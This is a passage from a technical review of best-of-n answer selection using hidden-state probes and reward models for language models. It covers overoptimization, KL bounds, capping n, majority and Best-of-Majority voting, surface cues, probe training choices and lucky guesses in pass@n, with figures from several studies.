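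Training on the right benchmark isn't always enough, because Math-Shepherd was trained on GSM8K and its accuracy there still fell. It may be poorly suited to the way the Llama models write their solutions, since its accuracy on Ministral-8B's responses to the same benchmark rose from 84.8% to 86.8%. The comparison shows that a probe can keep improving on pools where a poorly matched scorer fails, but not how the probe would perform on unfamiliar questions or with thousands of samples.

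### How strongly best-of-n selects

The usual reply to the overoptimization argument is that best-of-n, the common name for top-score selection, changes a model's behaviour only mildly. A short calculation gives its KL divergence from ordinary sampling. Replace each score by u, the share of responses that score lower. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is therefore

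KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

with u running from 0 to 1. This is the value that Gao and colleagues use. It is exact if responses never repeat and scores never tie, and otherwise it is an upper limit. A model that always gives the same response, for instance, has a divergence of zero for every n. At n = 64 the limit is about 3.2 nats. Selection also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have already changed.

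But 3.2 nats is enough to ruin accuracy on a question. Making a model always give an answer it would otherwise give 5% of the time takes only log 20, or 3.0 nats. This nearly happened on the invented question A, where a wrong answer given 5% of the time had the highest score and was selected from 96% of 64-sample pools. Keeping n at 64 still protects against much rarer errors.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach overoptimization. Best-of-n's KL is low partly because it selects more strongly per nat.

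The stronger part of the reply is that the candidates resemble the probe's training data. SWIFT's training set for each task contained 48,000 responses from the model whose answers it would later rank. About 750 of those would be in the top 1/64 by score, so training covered many responses like the winners of a 64-sample pool. Only about five would be in the top 1/10,000. This protection therefore weakens as n grows, and also when the questions change. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would fill in the parameters of a software call correctly. The AUROC was 0.986 on the kind of data used for training and 0.770 on a different dataset.

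The tabulated results for SWIFT and TrajSelector show no clear fall in accuracy, and neither do Xi and colleagues' figures for Qwen on TriviaQA. The largest drop for SWIFT on the mathematics and code tasks was one point. LiLaVe's top-score selection fell behind majority voting by 16 samples, but majority voting was improving, so this doesn't show that LiLaVe's own accuracy fell. The claim that probe-selected accuracy eventually falls therefore rests on theory and on results from other kinds of scorer. None of these probe results goes beyond 64 samples, while the accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was still rising at several hundred.

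### Limiting n, or declining to answer

The simplest precaution is to measure accuracy at several values of n on held-out questions and cap n near the peak. This requires labelled questions like those the system will face, and new measurements whenever the model, the sampling temperature or the mix of questions changes. The exact cap may not matter much. In the invented curve above, any n from 16 to 400 gives at least 94% of the peak gain. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions in most of their experiments even though accuracy peaked at 400, because 100 gave most of the benefit for a quarter of the computation.

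A threshold on the score also limits the damage, but leaves some questions unanswered. If a wrong answer loses c points and a correct one gains one, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 4, that is 80%. The threshold should be based on the observed accuracy of winning responses, because selection inflates their scores, and a winner that scores 0.8 may have less than an 80% chance of being right.

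To choose training data, Yu, Sun and colleagues sampled seven calls per instruction and kept the best-scoring one only if it passed a cut-off, usually 0.9 or 0.95. Adding these calls to a small labelled set raised the share of exactly correct calls from 51.6% to 59.6%, averaged over five models and seven datasets. Adding the model's own calls without filtering gave 53.9%. Discarding an instruction does little harm when building a training set, but leaving a user without an answer may do much more.

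### Letting common answers count

Voting makes it harder for a single overrated response to win. Cobbe and colleagues took a majority vote among only the solutions that the verifier ranked highest. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. As a share of the pool, voters fell from 3–5% to about 1%, so the verifier's ranking still excluded about 99% of the larger pool before the vote. LiLaVe used a gentler version of this method, in which every response votes and each vote is weighted by the response's score.

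Any vote requires checking whether answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays or programs. A vote can also reject a correct answer because it is rare. Suppose the correct answer makes up 5% of responses and scores 0.9, while a wrong one makes up 60% and scores 0.3. The wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 0.18 to 0.045, even though the probe scored the correct answer higher. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that for any fixed weighting, there are questions on which more samples never fix this problem. In their setting, where answers can earn partial credit, this holds even if every score is exactly right.

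They also prove that best-of-n is not scaling-monotonic. A scaling-monotonic method can reach any target error, however small, if the scorer's average squared error over ordinary responses, ε², is small enough, and it then stays within that target for every sufficiently large n. With best-of-n, once n is large enough that the pool is likely to contain a correct answer, there are questions on which the expected loss is at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and √(n·ε²). For a fixed scorer, this lower bound grows with n until it reaches a constant. The proof uses wrong answers that are too rare to affect the scorer's average error much but common enough to turn up in a large pool. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that accuracy will fall for any particular probe.

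The Best-of-Majority method first discards every answer that makes up less than a share α of the samples, then picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. If an answer makes up at least a share α of responses and its score is wrong by Δ, it adds at least α·Δ² to the average squared error. When that average is ε², Δ can be at most ε/√α, however many samples there are. For example, with ε² = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the score of any answer that the model gives at least 10% of the time is off by at most 0.1.

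Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority with answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, best-of-n tended to lose accuracy between 100 and 2,000 samples, while Best-of-Majority held roughly steady. On MATH-500 with 500 samples, best-of-n scored 83.6% and majority voting 86.4%. Dropping answers that appeared only once raised the best-of-n score to 86.0%, and requiring at least eight appearances raised it to 87.4%. The one-point lead over voting amounts to five problems, and the researchers compared the cut-offs on the test problems themselves, which favours the best one.

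Their version of best-of-n averages the scores of all responses that share an answer, which probably makes it more sensitive to the probe's errors than picking the single highest-scoring response. An answer that appears only once can keep a score that is high by chance, while averaging evens out the errors in a common answer's scores. The fall on AIME24 may therefore be steeper than it would be with plain top-score selection.

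The frequency cut-off is also hard to set. The proof sets it at three quarters of the correct answer's probability, which nobody knows in advance and which varies from question to question. For a correct answer that appears 5% of the time and ε² = 0.001, the simplest form of the guarantee requires about 3,200 samples. At n = 64, a cut-off of 1.5% removes nothing, because even an answer that appears once makes up 1.6% of the pool. A cut-off high enough to remove such answers also removes the correct answer whenever the model produced it only once.

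### Staying with the greedy answer unless the evidence is clear

Another way to reduce harm is to keep the greedy answer unless the probe scores a different answer much higher. Switching raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. When the greedy answer is right 90% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so switching because of a small difference in score is risky.

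Yu, Sun and colleagues included cautious rules of this kind in their study of software calls. Their probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes each parameter value, and a call's score is the average over its parameters. For each task, they used whichever selection rule did best on part of the training set. On ParamBench, their benchmark of cloud-network calls, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B got 105 of the 293 test calls (35.8%) exactly right with greedy decoding. With 12 further samples and a cautious rule, it got 130 right (44.4%).

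This is a large gain, but it isn't a clean test of choosing one response from many. The winning rule on that pool keeps the greedy values and decides which parameters to leave out. It can therefore build a call that none of the samples contained, so pass@n no longer limits its accuracy. A simpler test on the same benchmark used plain top-score selection with Qwen3-14B, without fine-tuning. The probe's choice was right 6.1 points more often than the greedy call, while choosing by the model's own log-probability did worse than greedy decoding.

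The cautious approach didn't always improve accuracy. On 318 calls from BFCL, a general function-calling benchmark, reranking 13 candidates with a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 75.5%. With 49 candidates, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.7%. These changes amount to about three calls lost and five gained, too few to show much about the effect of n. If anything, reranking did better with more candidates, which is the opposite of overoptimization. The approach also needs a new probe, and labelled examples to train it, for every new kind of task.

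## Why some measured curves climb and others stay flat

SWIFT's selected accuracy climbed with more samples on code and mathematics, while the probe that Xi and colleagues tested on factual questions stayed close to majority voting. The two experiments differ in more than the task. SWIFT reads every token of a response at every layer, while the other probe reads one token at one layer. SWIFT was trained on eight responses to each question, and the other probe on about one. The sampling temperature was 1.0 in one experiment and 0.6 in the other. Any of these differences could make a curve steeper, so comparing the two curves can't show which of them matters.

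### The task and the part of the response the probe reads

With four samples, Yudin found that the probe's lead over majority voting was much larger on TriviaQA than on MATH, using the same model and probe design. These results come closest to testing whether probes do worse on trivia mainly because a misremembered name leaves no visible error. They are hard to reconcile with that explanation, which predicts that the probe should do better on mathematics. However, the study is small, and the small lead on MATH may partly reflect how well voting works there.

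Probe accuracy also varies between reasoning tasks. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for every token. One test used synthetic logic questions, which give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A linear probe read the first 48 tokens of each response, before the model had stated an answer. Given a right and a wrong response to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). On GSM8K, the same kind of probe read 96 tokens and showed no measurable signal, scoring the right response higher in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%).

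The model matters too. When Kirin gave the same logic questions to a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the probe scored the right response higher in 57% of pairs, compared with 72% for Ouro-RLTT under the same scoring. The comparison is imperfect because the probe read only 32 tokens of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's responses, and at that point most of the ones Kirin inspected were still listing made-up answer options instead of reasoning. The two models also gave a mix of right and wrong responses on different questions.

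The choice of layer probably explains little of the difference between the curves. Xi and colleagues found that selection accuracy hardly varied with the layer. Their probe's calibration and ranking also changed little whether it read the running hidden state or the output of one of the sub-blocks that update it. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) varied the layer on GSM8K and found a signal across a wide range of layers, strongest in the upper part of the network.

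Li and Zhu's scorer is a transformer with about 2 million parameters that reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. They used it to pick one of eight responses from Qwen3 models of four sizes on four mathematics benchmarks. It matched or beat a text-reading scorer with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though a 7-billion-parameter reward model was better on the harder benchmarks. In a comparison of inputs, a scorer that read only text had a within-question AUROC of 0.519, barely above guessing, and did worse than every version that read hidden states.

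These results support reading hidden states along the whole response, at least in mathematics. But Li and Zhu tested selection at only one sample count, so their results can't show whether this method keeps accuracy rising over more samples. A direct test would use a one-token probe and a whole-response probe separately to select from the same existing pools of factual answers with reasoning, like those of Xi and colleagues.

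### Surface cues

A probe can also choose well by recognising visibly broken responses. Kirin sampled four responses to each logic question, with a limit of 448 tokens. About a quarter gave no readable final answer, usually because they ran out of tokens, and were counted as wrong. The surface selector that did as well as the probe on these responses used only the response's length, a length ratio, whether it had a final-answer line and whether it hit the token limit.

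| Pool of four responses | questions with right and wrong responses | right picks expected by chance | surface selector | probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sampled freely | 39 | 23.0 | 35 | 34 |
| readable answers only | 32 | 20.7 | 24 | 27 |

In the freely sampled pool, 34 of the 39 questions had at least one unreadable response. On 26 of those 34, every readable answer was right, so picking any readable response guaranteed a correct answer.

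To remove this shortcut, Kirin resampled each question until it had four readable answers. The probe still beat chance, with 27 correct picks out of 32. It got three more questions right than the surface selector, a difference of 9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −6 to 25, so the data are compatible with either a useful advantage from hidden states or none. If the observed difference stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 95 such questions.

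Avoiding broken responses gives a gain that soon runs out. Suppose a share b of the responses to a question is broken and a share q of the readable ones is correct. For a selector that rejects the broken responses and chooses at random among the rest, the earlier accept/reject formula becomes

accuracy = (1 − b^n) × q

With b = 25% and q = 80%, accuracy is 60% at n = 1, 75% at n = 2 and 79.7% at n = 4. It can never exceed 80%, because the selector cannot distinguish a readable right answer from a readable wrong one. With four samples, at least one response is almost always readable, so more samples add little.

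This rise can continue over a longer range on some benchmarks. On a question where 90% of responses are broken, a pool of 16 contains no readable response 19% of the time, and a pool of 64 almost always contains at least one. A small model that often rambles could therefore produce a curve that still climbs at 16 samples, even if the selector detects only rambling.

SWIFT's curves have roughly this shape, rising steeply up to four samples and little after 16, but a moderately good probe of correctness would produce the same shape. One result suggests that SWIFT does more than discard broken responses. The text-reading reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data had access to the same broken outputs, yet it was eight points less accurate than SWIFT on the Imbue code questions. Running a selector like Kirin's on SWIFT's response pools would show how much of the early gain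 can be explained by surface cues.

Other cues are less obvious than a missing answer line but still visible in the text. Kirin trained text classifiers on the 48 tokens the probe had read. DeBERTa, a language model commonly fine-tuned as a classifier, scored the right response higher in 72% of the 73 held-out pairs, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies did so in 75%. Neither result differs meaningfully from the probe's 74%.

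Much of the probe's signal seems to come from how early the model states its final answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs from the whole set, the model stated its final answer sooner in the wrong response. In those pairs, the probe preferred the right response 76% of the time, compared with 52% in the others. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it deserves some caution. But if it holds, the probe detects rushed responses and does little to distinguish between two that proceed at a normal pace.

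The strength of the text reader also affects how much hidden states appear to add. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 62% on the same 73 pairs, ten points below DeBERTa. With Qwen alone, the text might have seemed much less informative than it is. The near-chance text reader in Li and Zhu's comparison may also understate how much information the text contains.

### Labels pooled over questions, or right and wrong answers to the same question

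The training set of Xi and colleagues has about one response per question, so it contains almost no examples of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Training on it therefore rewards the probe for recognising easy questions.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, explain the problem by classifying each training example by whether the answer is right and whether the model knows the fact. A model tends to answer correctly when it knows a fact and wrongly when it doesn't, so most of its own labelled answers fall into those two groups. A probe can separate the groups by detecting whether the model knows the fact, without assessing the answer.

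Their alternative, knowledge-aware probing, trains only on questions the model seems able to answer. If the model's greedy answer matches the reference answer, they use it as the correct example. They then sample 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, which makes mistakes more likely, and choose one of the wrong ones at random. Every question contributes one right answer and one wrong one, so a feature that depends only on the question can't predict the label. The probe is a logistic regression that scores one answer at a time.

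Li and Zhu get a similar balance by using the same pairwise loss as Yudin, averaged over every pair of a correct and an incorrect response to a problem. Problems whose responses are all correct or all incorrect have no such pairs, so they are not used in training.

It seems reasonable that such training should improve selection, but there is little evidence that it does. Gekhman and colleagues state that they did not test whether the risks of ordinary training arise in their setting. Their method could also teach the probe to score answers higher for looking typical, because the correct examples are all greedy answers that match the reference wording, while the wrong ones come from very random sampling. A partial check is to select the answer to which the model gives the highest total probability. This reached 22.3% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 23.7% for the probe, so the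 probe does more than pick out probable answers, though its advantage is only 1.4 points.

Experiments that change the loss and little else have found small or inconsistent effects. When Guo and colleagues switched SWIFT to a pairwise loss, its average accuracy on MATH fell slightly. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a similar comparison, but its probes predict which of two replies people prefer instead of whether an answer is correct. A probe trained on 32,000 pairs chose the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and one trained on 64,000 single replies chose it 60.8% of the time, a difference that could be noise. The two probes used the same features but different amounts of regularisation.

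Those 64,000 single replies are presumably the two sides of the 32,000 pairs. If so, each conversation appears once with a preferred reply and once with a rejected one, and the probe trained on single replies gets the same contrasts as the pairwise probe. SWIFT's eight responses per question would also supply many such contrasts, whichever loss it uses. This suggests that the most important factor is whether the training set contains right and wrong answers to the same questions, and that the choice of loss matters less. Yudin's finding that a probe trained on single responses could have a higher AUROC and still select worse answers is some evidence against this, so the question remains open. Retraining the TriviaQA probe of Xi and colleagues on several responses per question, with each loss in turn, would do much to resolve it.

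### What a pool of 1,000 answers contains

Gekhman and colleagues also ran a selection test with 1,000 samples per question, whereas SWIFT's curves end at 64. The test used about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions from EntityQuestions, about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question, three models each gave one short answer by greedy decoding and 1,000 at a temperature of 1, all without reasoning. A larger language model graded the answers. The accuracies in the table are percentages, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

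| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| one random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| majority voting | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| probe, with the true answer added to the pool | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| gap recovered, from greedy | 15% | 16% | 4% | 11% |
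| gap recovered, from a random sample | 32% | 36% | 32% | 34% |

The same result can look like a substantial climb if the curve starts from the accuracy of a random sample, as SWIFT's curves appear to, or almost flat if it starts from that of the greedy answer. The probe recovers 34% of the gap measured from a random sample and 11% of the gap measured from the greedy answer. It gains 10.4 points over a random sample, but 7.9 of those only make up for the accuracy lost by sampling at a temperature of 1. For Gemma, 11.4 of the 12.4 points gained only make up for that loss.

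The probe beats majority voting for all three models, by 1.7 points on average. Xi and colleagues' probe did only about as well as voting on EntityQuestions. The difference might come from knowledge-aware training, but the models, questions and sample counts also differ.

Gemma's results also show that a probe can rank answers well on average but improve selection only slightly. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues measured the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scored higher. The probe's share was 57% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best score based on output probabilities for Gemma, but only 14% higher for Llama. Yet selecting answers with the probe improved on greedy accuracy by 1.0 point for Gemma and 3.3 for Llama. The ranking measure counts every distinct answer once and includes correct answers that the model never produced, whereas selection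 depends only on which sampled answer scores highest.

These accuracies are probably close to what many more samples would give. The probe takes the question and the short answer as input, so every copy of an answer gets the same score and repeats can't change the choice. For the questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers already seen. More samples would mostly bring repeats, with an occasional very rare new answer. But Gekhman and colleagues report only one pool size, so accuracy might have been higher with 50 or 100 samples.

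### Answers the model ranks first but never produces

On about 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to every pool that lacked it and let the probe choose again, the probe's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. So on roughly 8% of the questions, the probe scored the added answer above everything the model had produced.

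One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma answers "BMW" about 76% of the time. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, far above "BMW" at 0.024. Without "Volvo Buses" in the pool, the highest-scoring correct answer was "Volvo" at 0.080, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065.

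Neither pass@n nor the gap recovered shows that the probe would have chosen these missing answers. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that generation, as well as selection, limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Their figures support this, but selection is the larger problem for this probe. Out of 100 questions, the probe picks a correct answer on about 24 and picks a wrong one on about 21 even though a correct answer was sampled. On another 8, the correct answer was not sampled, but the probe would have picked it if it had been. On the remaining 47 or so, the correct answer was not sampled and the probe would not have picked it anyway.

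The eight-point gain is also an optimistic estimate of what more varied sampling could add. The test adds only the true answer to the pool, while a more varied sampler would also add wrong answers, some with high scores. The wording of the added answers may also have increased the gain, since the probe's correct training examples all matched reference answers exactly.

### How many samples a pool is worth

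Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, argue that a pool is worth much less than its size suggests. They borrow a formula from survey statistics, where interviewing ten people in one household tells you less than interviewing ten in different households. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two samples from the same question, then n samples are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

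independent ones. This effective number of samples can never exceed 1/ρ. In the repeated-sampling data that Brown and colleagues released, Bay and Yearick found values of ρ between about 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.5, a pool of 64 is worth 1.97 samples, and a pool of 10,000 is worth just under two.

This limit applies to estimating a model's average accuracy, not to selection. The correlation arises because some questions are easier than others, so more samples of one question add little information about the rest, but they do add chances of a correct answer to that question. Bay and Yearick also checked whether a question's success rate changed between five separate sampling sessions and found almost no variation beyond chance. This supports the assumption of independent samples behind the formulas for top-score selection. Curves are best measured on many questions, because even a huge pool of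 samples per question can't make up for having only 100 questions.

Another of their measures, the effective number of answers, bears directly on selection. It equals 1/Σp², where p is the share of samples that give a particular answer and the sum runs over all the different answers. Ten equally common answers count as ten, but if the model gives one answer half the time, the number stays below four however many others there are. With 256 samples per MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the median effective number was only about 13. Pass@n reached 88%, while majority voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples.

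Voting levels off because a large enough pool nearly always reveals the model's most common answer, after which the vote stops changing. A probe has no such fixed limit, and Bay and Yearick note that its ceiling depends on how well it ranks responses. A probe whose scores mostly follow how common an answer is will level off with the vote, but one that can tell a sound derivation from a faulty one can keep gaining, even from responses that end in answers already in the pool.

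Voting also benefits when wrong answers are scattered over many values, because the correct answer can then be the most common even if the model gives it less than half the time. This is why voting got 45% of these problems right, although the model answered only 20% of them correctly more than half the time. Scattered errors don't help top-score selection, which may be part of the reason LiLaVe fell behind voting on mathematics.

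### Lucky guesses in pass@n

Pass@n counts a question as solved even if the model reached the right answer by luck. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) measured how many problems guessing alone can solve. On 128 problems from MATH, they replaced the model's samples with a list of the most common answers in the training set, using the same list for every problem. A list of 1,000 guesses contained the right answer to 73% of the problems. Ten samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%, only six points below the 97% that the model reached with 1,000 samples.

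On EntityQuestions, from which Gekhman and colleagues also drew their questions, listing common answers to each type of question beat sampling from the model, given enough attempts. Weaker models' correct answers are more often lucky. Yona and colleagues inspected ten solutions by Pythia-12B, an older model, that reached the right answer to a MATH problem, and found wrong reasoning in nine. By contrast, Brown and colleagues had found valid reasoning in over 90% of 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to problems from GSM8K, which are easier than those in MATH.

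An unrecovered gap may therefore overstate the probe's errors. A probe is right to give nonsensical reasoning a low score, but it gets no credit for doing so if the reasoning happens to end in the right number. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing may account for some of the correct answers their probe missed, although they chose types of question with many possible answers to make lucky guesses less likely. Nobody has measured how much guessing contributed, but if it accounted for half of the 20.6 points between their probe and the perfect selector, removing the lucky guesses would lower the ceiling to 34.0%, and the probe would have recovered 20% of the gap from greedy decoding instead of 11%.

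Lucky guesses are most common when there are few possible answers. Kirin's logic questions have three options, so three random guesses include the right one 70% of the time, and six do so 91% of the time. On 180 harder logic questions, Ouro-RLTT produced at least one right answer in its first three samples on 75.0% of questions, and in six samples on 83.3%. A probe that chose among three samples was right on 40.6%. Luck could account for almost all of the 75.0% ceiling, so the gap between that ceiling and 40.6% is a poor measure of the probe.
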